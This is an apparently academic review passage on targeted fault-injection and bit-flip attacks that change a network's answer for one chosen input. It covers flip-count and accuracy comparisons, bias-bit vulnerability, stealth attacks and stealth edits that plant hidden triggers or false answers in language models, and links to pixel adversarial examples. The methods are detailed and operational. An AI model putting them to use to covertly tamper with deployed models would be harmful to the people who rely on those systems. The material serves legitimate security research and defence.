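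The solver is a form of ADMM, the splitting method that the fault sneaking attack also uses. It keeps one copy of the bits inside the cube and another on the sphere, along with a variable for the unused part of the flip limit. In each round, the solver moves each copy to the nearest point that satisfies its condition, then takes five gradient steps on b̂. These steps lower the losses and pull b̂ towards the copies, weakly at first and then more strongly. In the two runs that Bai and colleagues plotted, the losses first fell sharply and later rose a little, as the fractional bits settled at 0 or 1.

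Although the new conditions describe the same problem, the solver can settle on a set of flips that works when a smaller one exists, because a sphere is not a convex set. The way Bai and colleagues set the limit k also affects the flip counts. They start with k = 5, or 50 for a VGG-16 on ImageNet, and double it only after up to eight values of λ have failed. They also require a large lead. On ImageNet, the target's logit has to end at least 3 above the fixed threshold described earlier, and the source's logit at least 3 below it. On CIFAR-10 the amount is 10. Starting from a lower limit or requiring a smaller lead might reduce the counts further.

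### The methods compared on 2,000 images

Bai and colleagues ran four methods on the same 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet, with one attack per image. On CIFAR-10, each of the ten classes was the target for 100 images from other classes. On ImageNet, they picked 50 target classes at random and attacked 20 images for each. The networks were a ResNet-20 and a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 and another VGG-16 for ImageNet. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of flips.

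| Network | T-BFA | Fault sneaking | GDA | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 8-bit | 98.7%, 9.91 | 98.9%, 185.51 | 99.8%, 26.83 | 100%, 5.57 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 4-bit | 97.9%, 8.80 | 98.4%, 76.83 | 99.8%, 14.08 | 100%, 5.25 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8-bit | 96.7%, 14.53 | 96.8%, 253.92 | 100%, 21.54 | 100%, under 14.53 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 4-bit | 96.2%, 11.23 | 97.5%, 75.03 | 100%, 10.31 | 100%, 6.26 |
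| ImageNet, ResNet, 8-bit | 79.3%, 24.57 | 99.7%, 441.21 | 100%, 18.54 | 100%, 7.37 |
| ImageNet, ResNet, 4-bit | 80.4%, 24.79 | 99.9%, 157.53 | 100%, 11.45 | 100%, 7.96 |
| ImageNet, VGG, 8-bit | 84.5%, 363.78 | 100%, 1,030.03 | 100%, 197.05 | 100%, 69.89 |
| ImageNet, VGG, 4-bit | 84.3%, 350.33 | 100%, 441.32 | 100%, 107.18 | 100%, 69.72 |

Integer programming never failed and always needed the fewest bit flips. It took 113 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, which is slower than GDA but hardly matters to someone changing one answer. Plain retraining of the last layer, which Bai and colleagues included as a baseline, flipped about 277,000 bits on the 8-bit ResNet-18.

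None of the other methods was designed to relabel a single image by flipping bits. GDA and the fault sneaking attack choose new values for weights, and Bai and colleagues had to adapt both to quantised networks. T-BFA chooses bits, but it aims to relabel a whole class of images. On ImageNet it succeeded for 79.3% of the chosen images, so about one in five kept its label or got a wrong label other than the target. Its average of 24.57 flips was meant to relabel many more images than the chosen one, and T-BFA may still be the better method for an attacker who wants to do that.

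The comparison with GDA is more informative because GDA had the easier task. It used no reference inputs, so any set of flips that satisfied the integer programme would also have worked for GDA. GDA still made two and a half times as many flips on the 8-bit ResNet-18, probably because it searches for small changes in weights, and a small change in value can require many flips. For example, changing a stored number from 63 to 64 flips seven bits.

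The 4-bit results fit this explanation. Reducing each weight from 8 bits to 4 cut GDA's bit flips by 38–52% and the fault sneaking attack's by 57–70%, because each altered weight has fewer bits that can differ. Integer programming's flips barely fell on the three networks with counts for both formats. It probably relies on a few high-value bits, which have about the same effect in both formats.

All four methods needed many more flips on the ImageNet VGG-16 than on the ResNet-18. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to VGG's greater width. Its last layer receives 4,096 features, compared with 512 for the ResNet-18, so each weight may contribute a smaller part of the logit. The starting limit of 50 probably also keeps the average high for integer programming.

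### Why other sources give GDA hundreds of changes

GDA's 26.83 flips on the CIFAR-10 ResNet seem to conflict with *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, which says that GDA needs hundreds of faults on a typical ResNet for the same images. Counting changed weights instead of flipped bits would not explain the difference, because each changed weight has at least one flipped bit, so 26.83 flips can change at most about 27 weights.

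The two figures come from different versions of the attack. The overview describes the 2017 original, which worked on floating-point networks. Rakin and colleagues list that original at 198 bit flips, a number they took from the paper by Liu and colleagues. It is probably the number of changed parameters instead, because changing a floating-point number to an arbitrary new value usually alters many of its 32 bits.

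The adapted version runs on a quantised network and rounds the weights during the search. A weight that moves by less than half a quantisation step returns to its old value, so rounding removes many tiny changes before GDA's own compression begins. The overview notes that the choice of layer also matters. None of these sources tests both versions on the same network, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes. The low count is best read as a result for GDA on quantised networks, and the high count as a result for the original version.

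### Newer architectures

The networks in this comparison date from the mid-2010s. Later work has applied targeted bit flips to other kinds of model, with somewhat different aims. *TFL* (2026) attacks large language models, steering them towards particular false answers. Its search gives each candidate bit an impact score and a utility score, which measures the harm to ordinary tasks. It reports precise control with few side effects across several models and number formats. It leaves vision transformers, the main successors to networks like ResNet, for future work.

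In the study of robot models, which is mainly about making robots fail at their tasks, the number of flips needed depended heavily on how a model produces its movements. With 4-bit weights, two well-chosen flips made a model that picks movements from a discrete list fail completely. Another model, π₀, which generates continuous movements, withstood about 100. Because these numbers differ so much, the five to eight flips needed on a ResNet may not carry over to newer image classifiers.

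### The parameters that quantisation leaves out

Quantised networks store some parameters at higher precision than others. When a layer multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations and adds up the products, the total soon exceeds eight bits, so the hardware stores it in a 32-bit integer. The layer's bias is added to this total, so it also has 32 bits. There are few biases, so the extra precision takes little memory. Quantised language models also keep the weights of their normalisation layers at higher precision.

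If s is the value of one unit in the 32-bit total, flipping bit k of a bias changes it by s · 2ᵏ, and k can be as high as 31. Flipping one of the highest bits pushes the outputs that use this bias to the limit of their range on every input. In 2026, Abumandour and colleagues flipped random bits in six quantised networks, five for images and one for speech, and measured the squared change in the logits. This was between 65 and 12,000 times as large for a typical group of biases as for a typical group of 8-bit weights. In a ResNet18, one random flip among the high-precision parameters lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with zero for one among the 8-bit weights.

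The earlier experiments missed this because they spread their flips over all the bits. The 8-bit weights hold between 90.3 and 99.8% of the parameter bits in these six networks, so a random flip nearly always lands in one of them and has little effect. Quantisation therefore protects a network against random faults, but much less against an attacker who can choose which bits to flip. Reducing the weights further, to six or four bits, did not help, because the biases stayed at 32 bits. Abumandour and colleagues' attack still reduced two ResNets to chance accuracy in at least 94.6% of runs.

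They did not try to change one chosen answer, but the arithmetic suggests that a single flip could often do it. Suppose that s is 0.0001 and the target trails by 2. Bit 15 of the target's output bias is worth 2¹⁵ × 0.0001, or about 3.3. If that bit is 0, as it is for any small positive bias, flipping it gives the chosen input its target label, unless the output's range caps the logit before it takes the lead. This flip is a single bias attack with steps restricted to powers of two, and it has the same drawback of raising the target's logit equally on every input. Bai and colleagues flip only weights, so their counts do not show how few flips an attacker with access to the biases would need.

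## What the change does to all other inputs

The network uses the altered parameters for every input, yet the integer-programming attack of Bai and colleagues lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.09 percentage points. This is partly because training drives the slope of the average loss close to zero, but not the slope of an individual input's margin. Small parameter changes therefore do little harm to ordinary inputs on average but can still shift the chosen input's margin.

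### Slope, curvature and the least harmful parameter

Where the average loss has almost no slope, the effect of a small change depends mainly on curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the chosen input's margin for parameter i, and let Hᵢᵢ be the curvature of the average loss for the same parameter. If the parameter moves by δᵢ in the direction that lowers the margin, then approximately

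fall in the margin = |gᵢ||δᵢ|  and  rise in the average loss = ½Hᵢᵢδᵢ².

The effect on the chosen input grows in proportion to the step size, but the harm to other inputs grows with the square of the step size, so halving the step halves the effect and cuts the harm to a quarter.

To lower the margin by m, the parameter must move by m/|gᵢ|. Putting this step into the second formula gives

rise in the average loss = ½Hᵢᵢm²/gᵢ² = m²/(2rᵢ²), where rᵢ = |gᵢ|/√Hᵢᵢ.

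For a fixed effect on the chosen input, the least harmful single parameter to change is the one with the largest gradient magnitude divided by the square root of its curvature, which may not be the one with the largest gradient. Suppose one parameter has a gradient of 4 and a curvature of 8, while another has a gradient of 2 and a curvature of 1. To lower the margin by 2, the first must move by 0.5, which raises the average loss by 1. The second must move by 1, but this raises the average loss by only 0.5.

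Changing both parameters raises the average loss even less. If their effects on that loss do not interact, the best combination moves each parameter in proportion to gᵢ/Hᵢᵢ and raises the loss by m²/(2Σrᵢ²), which is 0.33 here. An attacker who wants to change few parameters gives up this benefit.

For a last-layer weight that multiplies feature a and feeds a class with probability p, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss is the average of p(1 − p)a² over ordinary inputs. An input contributes almost nothing if the network is nearly certain about that class, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. The best target-class weight to change multiplies a feature that is strong in the chosen input but weak in the inputs that the network might confuse with the target class. If the feature is zero for all other inputs, the curvature is zero and the change does them no harm.

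The standard second-order approximation of a loss around a minimum holds only for small steps. A bit flip can move a weight by more than the largest weight in its layer, and a large change can switch ReLU units on or off, so the squared term may predict the harm to other inputs badly. The slope is also never exactly zero, because training usually stops before the minimum, quantisation moves the parameters afterwards, and new inputs have a slightly different average loss from the training data. For very small steps, this remaining slope matters more than the curvature.

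Tiny effects also add up over millions of parameters. Sun and colleagues cut a ResNet-34's accuracy by 50 points this way, with changes of at most 0.001. The average loss is an imperfect guide to accuracy, because the number of labels that change when it rises depends on the margins. A rise can change many labels if it falls on inputs with small margins, or none if every margin stays above zero.

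### Limiting the harm

The simplest precaution is to take small steps and stop as soon as the margin becomes positive. By the approximation above, moving the parameters twice as far as necessary quadruples the rise in the average loss. Stopping early limits how far the parameters move, but the direction still depends only on the chosen input.

Capping each individual change keeps any parameter from moving far, but the attacker then has to change more parameters, including some with high curvature. In the watermark experiment of Goldberger and colleagues, minimizing the largest individual change made the harm more predictable than minimizing the L1 norm did, but larger on average.

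A penalty on reference inputs is the only one of these precautions that uses information about other inputs, but it works poorly by itself. In one baseline, Bai and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-18 with the same 512 reference images as their own method and no limit on the number of bits flipped. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.50% to 59.33% with 8-bit weights, and from 66.77% to 15.65% with 4-bit weights. GDA, which used no reference images and made far fewer changes, lost only about 0.2 points on each network.

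The number of flips allowed affects accuracy even when the attacker uses reference images. Bai and colleagues varied this limit while keeping the success rate at 100%. As they allowed more flips, accuracy first rose, probably because the search had more ways to avoid harming the reference images, and then fell. With at most 20 flips on CIFAR-10, the attack always succeeded while λ, the weight on the reference images, was below 20. Higher values preserved more accuracy but made the attack fail more often.

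Evans and Tanner require the reference inputs to keep exactly the same logits, which can cause large changes to other inputs' logits when a reference input closely resembles the chosen one. For example, the earlier chosen input has features (4, 2, 1, 0) and a margin of 2. If a reference input has features (4, 2, 1, 0.1), the change can use only the small difference between the two. Its length rises from 0.31 to about 14, most of it in the weights on the fourth feature. For an input with features (0, 2, 4, 1), the target logit then falls by about 19 relative to the source logit. A penalty that protects only labels avoids this problem because it lets the reference input's logits shift as long as its label stays the same.

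If the chosen input's features are an exact combination of the reference inputs' features, no change to the layer can meet all the requirements. Evans and Tanner's formula then gives the closest compromise, which may leave the chosen input with its old label.

They also prove that an exact change made to alter the output for only one input has rank 1, so the layer's outputs for all other inputs move along the same line, by different amounts and possibly in opposite directions. In the last layer, a change that lowers the source logit and raises the target logit for the chosen input can therefore affect only those two logits for any other input.

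### How many reference images fault sneaking needs

Zhao and colleagues measured clean accuracy on their two small networks after the fault sneaking attack, which could change any parameter in the last layer. The total in each column includes the images whose label had to change, so a total of 50 with one such image leaves 49 reference images.

| Images to change | 50 in total | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
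|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 85.2% | 96.9% | 96.7% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| MNIST, 4 | 64.7% | 81.3% | 95.4% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, 16 | 29.7% | 65.2% | 92.6% | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 57.7% | 67.5% | 72.3% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 44.9% | 55.8% | 69.6% | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 | 18.3% | 31.5% | 35.4% | 73.2% | 76.4% |

The unaltered networks had accuracies of 99.5% and 79.5%. For one changed image, nearly all the benefit came from the first 500 reference images. Reference images probably help by limiting which parameter changes are possible. Each one imposes nine inequalities, so 49 impose 441 on a layer with 2,010 parameters, and many changes satisfy all of them but still damage the classification of other images. With 999 reference images there are 8,991 inequalities, and far fewer changes satisfy them all.

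Even in the best MNIST result, accuracy on the 10,000 test images fell from 99.5% to 98.7%, so the number of errors rose from about 50 to about 130. Changing the label of one input therefore made the network misclassify at least 80 images that it had classified correctly before.

Zhao and colleagues compare fault sneaking's smallest accuracy losses, 0.8 points on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, with GDA's smallest losses of 3.86 and 2.35 points. The comparison favours fault sneaking because it had 999 reference images and GDA had none. With 49 reference images, fault sneaking lost 14.3 points on MNIST and 21.8 on CIFAR-10, far more than GDA. With 199, it still lost 7.2 points on CIFAR-10. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the reference images, not the search method. Fault sneaking may depend on them more than GDA does, because a penalty on the number of changed parameters doesn't limit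 the size of each change.

The attack could also relabel only a limited number of images at once. Nearly every attempt succeeded with fewer than ten images. When Zhao and colleagues tried to relabel more, the number that received their target labels stayed at about ten. They describe this limit as the network's tolerance for hidden faults.

For small sets of images, however, the layer has enough parameters to do better. It receives 200 features, so if the feature vectors of 50 images are linearly independent, some change to the weights gives all 50 images any labels the attacker wants. A failure at that size would come from the search for that change. With 1,000 images, the requirements far outnumber the parameters, and the layer may be unable to give every image its chosen label. The accuracies for 16 images were probably measured on networks in which only about ten of the 16 labels had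 changed.

### Large losses on CIFAR-10 and small ones on ImageNet

Bai and colleagues report clean accuracy averaged over the same 1,000 attacks per dataset as their flip counts.

| Network | Before | T-BFA | Fault sneaking | GDA | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 8-bit | 92.16% | 87.56% | 88.38% | 86.73% | 88.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 4-bit | 91.90% | 86.46% | 87.73% | 86.25% | 87.82% |
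| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8-bit | 93.20% | 89.83% | 88.80% | 85.51% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 4-bit | 92.61% | 88.74% | 87.58% | 85.08% | 85.91% |
| ImageNet, ResNet, 8-bit | 69.50% | 68.71% | 69.27% | 69.26% | 69.41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet, 4-bit | 66.77% | 65.86% | 66.44% | 66.54% | 66.69% |
| ImageNet, VGG, 8-bit | 73.31% | 73.09% | 73.28% | 73.29% | 73.28% |
| ImageNet, VGG, 4-bit | 71.76% | 71.49% | 71.69% | 71.73% | 71.73% |

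The method that flipped the fewest bits did not always lose the least accuracy on other inputs. On the CIFAR-10 VGG, integer programming flipped the fewest bits but lost about 7 points, while T-BFA lost less than 4. On the 8-bit ResNets, GDA lost 5.43 points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.24 on ImageNet, and integer programming lost 3.96 and 0.09 respectively. Bai and colleagues attribute GDA's weaker results on CIFAR-10 to its lack of reference images, but this does not explain why every method lost so much less accuracy on ImageNet.

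Much of the gap probably comes from the number of classes. Integer programming changes only the weights of the source and target classes. One class makes up 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images but only 0.1% of the ImageNet validation images, so the same damage to one class lowers ImageNet's average accuracy by a hundredth as much. Relative to class size, the attack did more damage on ImageNet. Its loss of 0.09 points there is about 45 of 50,000 images, or 90% of one class, while its loss of 3.96 points on CIFAR-10 is about 400 of 10,000 images, or 40% of one class.

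Some of the 45 images probably belong to classes other than the source class. At 69.5% accuracy, the unaltered ResNet-18 correctly labels roughly 35 of the 50 validation images in an average class. Even if the altered network mislabeled all 35, about ten of the 45 would remain. Those ten probably now get the target label, because raising the target's weights can have that effect on images of any class.

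Bai and colleagues also required a much larger lead for the chosen label on CIFAR-10 (10) than on ImageNet (usually 3). If harm grows with the square of the change, requiring a lead about three times as large could cause roughly ten times as much harm. This estimate is rough because the attack must also overcome the original label's lead, and bit flips are not small steps.

The number of features seems to matter less, even though more features should leave more room for a change that affects only one input. The ImageNet ResNet has more features than the CIFAR-10 one, but when Bai and colleagues made the CIFAR-10 ResNet two, three and four times as wide, integer programming still lost 3.33, 3.48 and 4.08 points.

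Bai and colleagues also varied the number of reference images from 25 to 800 on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 ResNet. Accuracy improved markedly up to about 200 images and little after that. With fault sneaking on CIFAR-10, accuracy kept improving up to about 500 images, probably because that attack changes many more parameters and so can do harm in more ways. On ImageNet, they used only 512 reference images for 1,000 classes. If they drew these at random, about 60% of such sets would contain no image of the source class, so the penalty would often do little to protect the class most at risk.

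### Damage concentrated in a few classes

Average accuracy over all classes can hide this kind of damage almost completely. An ImageNet classifier that never recognised one of its 1,000 classes would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of clean accuracy, but anyone relying on it to recognise that class would notice at once. Separate accuracies for the source and target classes would reveal the problem, as would the share of all test images whose predicted label changed. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues include these figures in their main accuracy tables.

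The attack can also damage classes other than the source and target. Bai and colleagues trained a small network to sort points in a plane into four classes, then changed its parameters so that it assigned one point from class 3 to class 1. In their plot of the regions assigned to each class, GDA changed the boundaries drastically, most of all for class 0. Integer programming changed them mainly near the chosen point. Fault sneaking produced a similar plot but needed about ten times as many flips. The inputs have only two dimensions, so the plot doesn't show how common this damage is in image networks.

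### A unit that responds to one input

Reference inputs protect only the inputs the attacker has and others like them. *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Higham and Gorban, 2020) proposes a different method, called a stealth attack. The attacker adds a single unit that outputs zero for ordinary inputs and a large value for one input, the trigger. The owner tests the network on M secret inputs. The attack succeeds if the trigger gets the output the attacker wants and the owner's tests show no noticeable change.

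Let x′ be the trigger's feature vector and x that of another input, both scaled to a length of at most 1. With ReLU, the added unit computes

D · ReLU(κ(x · x′ − ½(1 + γ)‖x′‖²)),

where D and κ are positive and γ is a number below 1. For the trigger itself, x · x′ equals ‖x′‖², which is above the threshold, so the unit switches on. For any input with x · x′ at most γ‖x′‖², the unit outputs exactly zero. A linear change to the last layer cannot do this, because it shifts every input whose features overlap with those of the chosen one.

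The attacker picks x′ at random from the n-dimensional ball of radius 1. For a given test input x, the unsafe choices of x′ are those with x · x′ above γ‖x′‖². Completing the square shows that they lie in a smaller ball of radius ‖x‖/(2γ). This ball has at most (1/(2γ))ⁿ times the volume of the large one. Adding up the risk over all M tests gives

probability of success ≥ 1 − M(1/(2γ))ⁿ.

With γ = 0.9, 20 dimensions and 1,000 secret tests, the attack succeeds at least 99.2% of the time. With ten dimensions, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. With 200 dimensions, the owner would need about 10⁵¹ tests before the guarantee disappeared.

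However, the proof requires a random feature vector, and the attacker has to find an input that produces it, so the trigger is not an image that someone else supplies. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, came closer to the one-input problem by searching for a trigger whose features lie near those of a chosen image. Their triggers were still altered images, which looked almost the same as the originals on CIFAR-10 but visibly different on MNIST.

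The guarantee also depends on how precisely the search can produce the requested features. For 200 dimensions and 2,500 tests, with one choice of settings, the guarantee was 95.6% when the error was 1% and only 10.5% when the error was 5%. If the features of ordinary inputs are also well spread out, a second theorem raises the 10.5% to 99.0%.

Tyukin and colleagues counted an attack on CIFAR-10 as successful only if the added unit output zero for all 1,000 images in the secret set. This is a much stricter requirement than preserving clean accuracy. They succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. Only about nine of the 128 features were nonzero for a typical image, so the attack had far fewer usable dimensions than the layer's size suggests. On MNIST, they succeeded in all 20 attempts.

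Adding a unit changes the network's structure, so they also tried replacing an existing one. They chose the unit with the smallest outgoing weights because removing it was least likely to affect the network's other outputs. This worked in 17 of 20 attempts on MNIST. In the CIFAR-10 network, 85 of 128 units could each be removed individually without changing any label in the secret set. But replacing a unit is not a sparse change, since in the MNIST network it can alter 211 parameters (200 incoming weights, a bias and ten outgoing weights), about as many as the 222 that fault sneaking changed for one image.

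### Edits for one unaltered prompt

Language models have a closer counterpart to the one-input problem, because the input is a fixed piece of text. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) replace one unit in a chosen layer. Its new incoming weights detect the features of a single prompt, and its new outgoing weights produce the response the editor wants. The same method can correct a known mistake or plant a false answer.

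Their guarantee concerns the probability q that a random prompt also activates the detector. When all feature vectors have length 1, a short argument gives the bound. If two random prompts both activate the detector, their features lie within some angle of the chosen prompt's, so they lie within twice that angle of each other. Two independent prompts both activate it with probability q². Therefore q² is at most P, the probability that two random prompts have features that close together, and

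q ≤ √P.

If one pair of prompts in a million is that close, at most one prompt in a thousand activates the detector. Sutton and colleagues express the bound in terms of intrinsic dimension, which rises as P falls. This dimension depends on how the features are spread out, and it was typically much lower than the number of features.

One experiment tested 1,000 edits from each of two sets of factual prompts, one edit at a time, on Llama 3 8b, GPT-J and the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model. In the middle and later layers, virtually no other prompt in the same set activated the edit's detector. In early layers, where the intrinsic dimension was lower, other prompts activated it more often. The guarantee covers random prompts, so a close variant of the chosen prompt could still activate the detector.

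The edits still had some effect on other text. In the later layers, most of this effect came from removing the old unit, whereas in the early layers it came from the edit itself. Sutton and colleagues contrast their method with ROME and MEMIT, which change factual associations by making linear edits to the model's features. Each of these edits slightly alters the features of every input, so many edits may add up to noticeable damage.

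Inserting a new block with one unit per edit avoids removing existing units. This method corrected 1,000 or 4,000 prompts at once with very few false activations. Fault sneaking's limit is much lower, at about ten images, but it has to fit all its changes into parameters that already serve other inputs, while the new block adds separate parameters for each edit.

In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the detector in image networks again, this time as a hidden mark that lets owners recognise a stolen copy. They prove new bounds on false activations, which they say also apply to stealth attacks. In one version, they add the detector's weights to those of an existing unit instead of replacing them. The unit keeps its old function but no longer stays at zero on ordinary images, so the change may slightly disturb the network's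 response to each of them. The trigger is again an image optimised to activate the detector, so the same guarantee does not cover an unaltered photograph.

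## Changing parameters compared with changing pixels

An attacker who can edit the chosen input has no need to touch the network. Researchers had studied such pixel attacks for several years before Liu and colleagues attacked parameters in 2017, and both kinds of attack solve nearly the same problem. If m(θ, x) is the margin of input x in a network with parameters θ, the attacker looks for one of these:

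- parameter attack: a small δ with m(θ + δ, x) < 0
- pixel attack: a small d with m(θ, x + d) < 0

In both cases the target label must also score higher than every other class, not only the original one. A pixel's value has to stay between black and white, and the attacker usually wants people not to notice the change. A parameter's value has to stay within its number format, and the change must not alter the labels of other inputs. A pixel attack meets that last condition automatically. Many pixel attacks are also untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. This is easier than producing one chosen label, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those of the one-input parameter attacks.

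### A signed step on pixels or on parameters

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss J for the correct label:

d = ε · sign(∂J/∂x)

It takes one backward pass. An attacker who wants a particular label steps against the gradient of the loss for that label instead.

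Goodfellow and colleagues explain the method's success with a linear score w · x. Adding d to x changes the score by w · d. If every entry of d has size ε and the same sign as its weight, the score rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sum grows with the number of pixels, although no pixel changes by more than ε. In a 28 × 28 image with weights of average size 0.1, changing each pixel by 0.02 in this way raises the score by about 1.6.

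On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of 0.25 made a softmax classifier mislabel 99.9% of test images and a deeper network 89.4%. People can still read the digits easily after a step of this size because the digits are almost purely black and white. A step of 0.1 made a convolutional network mislabel 87% of CIFAR-10 images.

The same step on parameters is δ = −ε · sign(∂m/∂θ), which lowers the margin the most under the linear approximation when no parameter may move by more than ε. In the fifteen-parameter classifier, the chosen image has pixels (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5) and a margin of 1.2 for chicken over cat. Eight parameters have nonzero gradients, whose sizes add up to 6, so moving each by 0.217 lowers the margin to −0.1. For the pixel version, suppose the chicken weights minus the cat weights are (1.4, −1.2, 0.8, 0.8) and the two biases are equal. Lowering the first and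 fourth pixels by 0.38 and raising the second by 0.38 also lowers the margin to about −0.1. Lowering the third pixel would reduce the margin further, but it is already black.

Many small changes add up among parameters just as they do among pixels, as Sun and colleagues' attack on a ResNet-34 showed.

### Changing only a few pixels

The Jacobian saliency attack, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, changes few pixels, but by large amounts. It computes how each output changes with each pixel and gives pixel i the score

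(∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|,

where Fₜ is the output for the target label. The score is zero if brightening the pixel would lower the target's output or raise the total of the others. The attacker sets the best pixels to full brightness, recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the label changes. A second version of the score finds pixels to darken.

Few single pixels both raise the target's output and lower the total of the other outputs, so the attack picks pixels in pairs. In one example, brightening a pixel changes the target's output at a rate of 5 and the total of the others at a rate of 0.1, which fails the second condition. Another pixel has rates of −0.5 and −6, which fails the first. Together they have rates of 4.5 and −5.9, which meets both. These rates could not come from softmax probabilities, because those always sum to 1 and any gain for the target is an equal loss for the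 rest. The pair rule is therefore useful only with outputs that can change independently, such as logits.

On handwritten digits, the attack produced the chosen label 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

The parameter attack most similar to it is the progressive bit search, which also picks a variable by its gradient, changes it by a large amount and recomputes the gradients. The saliency score does not work well for parameters. A last-layer weight affects only one logit, so one of the score's two factors is always zero for a single weight, which makes the score zero. Pairs of weights can score above zero, but the score adds up the effects on all the competing classes. It would therefore rate lowering a dog weight as highly as lowering the chicken weight on the same feature, although only the chicken weight affects the margin.

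Later attacks need a much smaller share of the pixels. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) changed about 0.5% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, using a local search that needs no gradients. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) can limit how many single colour values, whole pixels or groups change, so the number of changes also depends on which of these is counted.

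The usual benchmark in 2026 is an ensemble of two gradient-based attacks and one random search. An image counts as broken if any of the three changes its label. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) replaces the ensemble with a single attack that does about as well using less than half the computation. An attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, and the table gives the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after each attack.

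| Network | Pixels changed | After the ensemble | After the single attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 of 1,024 | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 10 of 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks | 20 of 1,024 | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 20 of 50,176 | 17.6% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 50 of 50,176 | 2.6% | 3.3% |

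The single attack keeps the number of altered pixels fixed and repeatedly swaps which pixels are altered. Gradients, with some randomness, guide the choice of pixels, and the gradients' signs determine the new colours. The attack keeps a swap only if it improves the true loss. This check matters because completely changing a pixel is a large step, and gradients can predict the effects of large steps poorly. On ImageNet, the margin change that the gradient predicted for an added pixel was almost uncorrelated, or negatively correlated, with the actual change. When the attack accepted every swap, the share of images that kept their correct labels rose by 9 to 29 percentage points. The progressive bit search likewise uses gradients to propose changes and the loss to check them, and flipping a weight's top bit is also a large step.

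Training a network against sparse attacks helps, but the protection is far from complete. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) compares six networks trained this way on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The networks labelled 64 to 71% of unaltered images correctly, and 42 to 55% after the attack ensemble had changed up to ten pixels in each image.

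### A pixel change rewritten as a bias change

In a network with a fully connected first layer, every pixel attack has an exact equivalent among the parameters. If the layer has weights W₁ and biases b₁, then

W₁(x + d) + b₁ = W₁x + (b₁ + W₁d).

The left side is what the original network computes for the altered image, and the right side is what it computes for the original image after the attacker adds W₁d to the first-layer biases. The later layers receive the same numbers either way, so the logits are identical. This holds for a change of any size because it does not rely on a linear approximation of the whole network.

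The equation also holds for every other input x′, so the network with the new biases labels x′ exactly as the original network would label x′ + d. A change made for one image therefore has the same effect as a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern added to every input. The attacker can measure the harm before changing any parameter by adding d to ordinary images and counting how many change label. Some of the resulting images will have pixels brighter than white or darker than black, but the network can still process them.

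The fifteen-parameter classifier has only one layer, so the pixel change of 0.38 has the same effect on the image's classification as lowering the chicken bias by 1.3 relative to the cat bias. Making that bias change instead would be a form of the single bias attack and would do the same harm to other images. In larger networks, changing a few pixels is usually equivalent to changing many first-layer biases, because each pixel affects every first-layer unit that has a nonzero weight on it.

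Changing the first-layer weights instead makes the effect less uniform. By Evans and Tanner's formula, the shortest weight change that has the same effect on x is

ΔW = W₁d xᵀ/‖x‖².

For another input x′, this is equivalent to adding d multiplied by (x · x′)/‖x‖². An image with pixels (0, 1, 1, 0) would get a third of d, and an image that shares no bright pixels with x would get none.

Some bias changes have no equivalent pixel change. To match a bias change β, the attacker needs a pixel change d with W₁d = β. If the layer has 1,000 units and the image has 784 pixels, this gives 1,000 equations in 784 unknowns, which have no solution for most β. If the layer has fewer units than the image has pixels, a solution usually exists, but it may require pixel values outside the range from black to white. An exact match is not always necessary, because a ReLU unit that is inactive both before and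 after the change outputs zero either way.

The equivalence fails for most pixel changes in convolutional layers, where each filter uses the same bias at every position. The first layer of a standard ResNet-50 applies 64 filters at 112 × 112 positions. Changing one pixel affects only the few positions where the filters cover it, but changing a filter's bias shifts all 12,544 of its outputs equally. A pixel change d can match a bias change only if it shifts the filter's output by the same amount at every position. A uniform change in brightness does this, except near the image's edges.

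In *Beneficial Perturbation Network for designing general adaptive artificial intelligence systems*, Wen, Rios and colleagues (2020) deliberately use bias changes as shared perturbations. A network that learns several tasks in turn tends to forget the earlier ones. To counter this, they add a separate set of biases to every layer for each task and compute them with signed gradient steps towards the correct labels. Switching to a task's biases helps the network with all inputs of that task, and each set adds about 0.3% to the number of parameters.

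### Reach, access and cost

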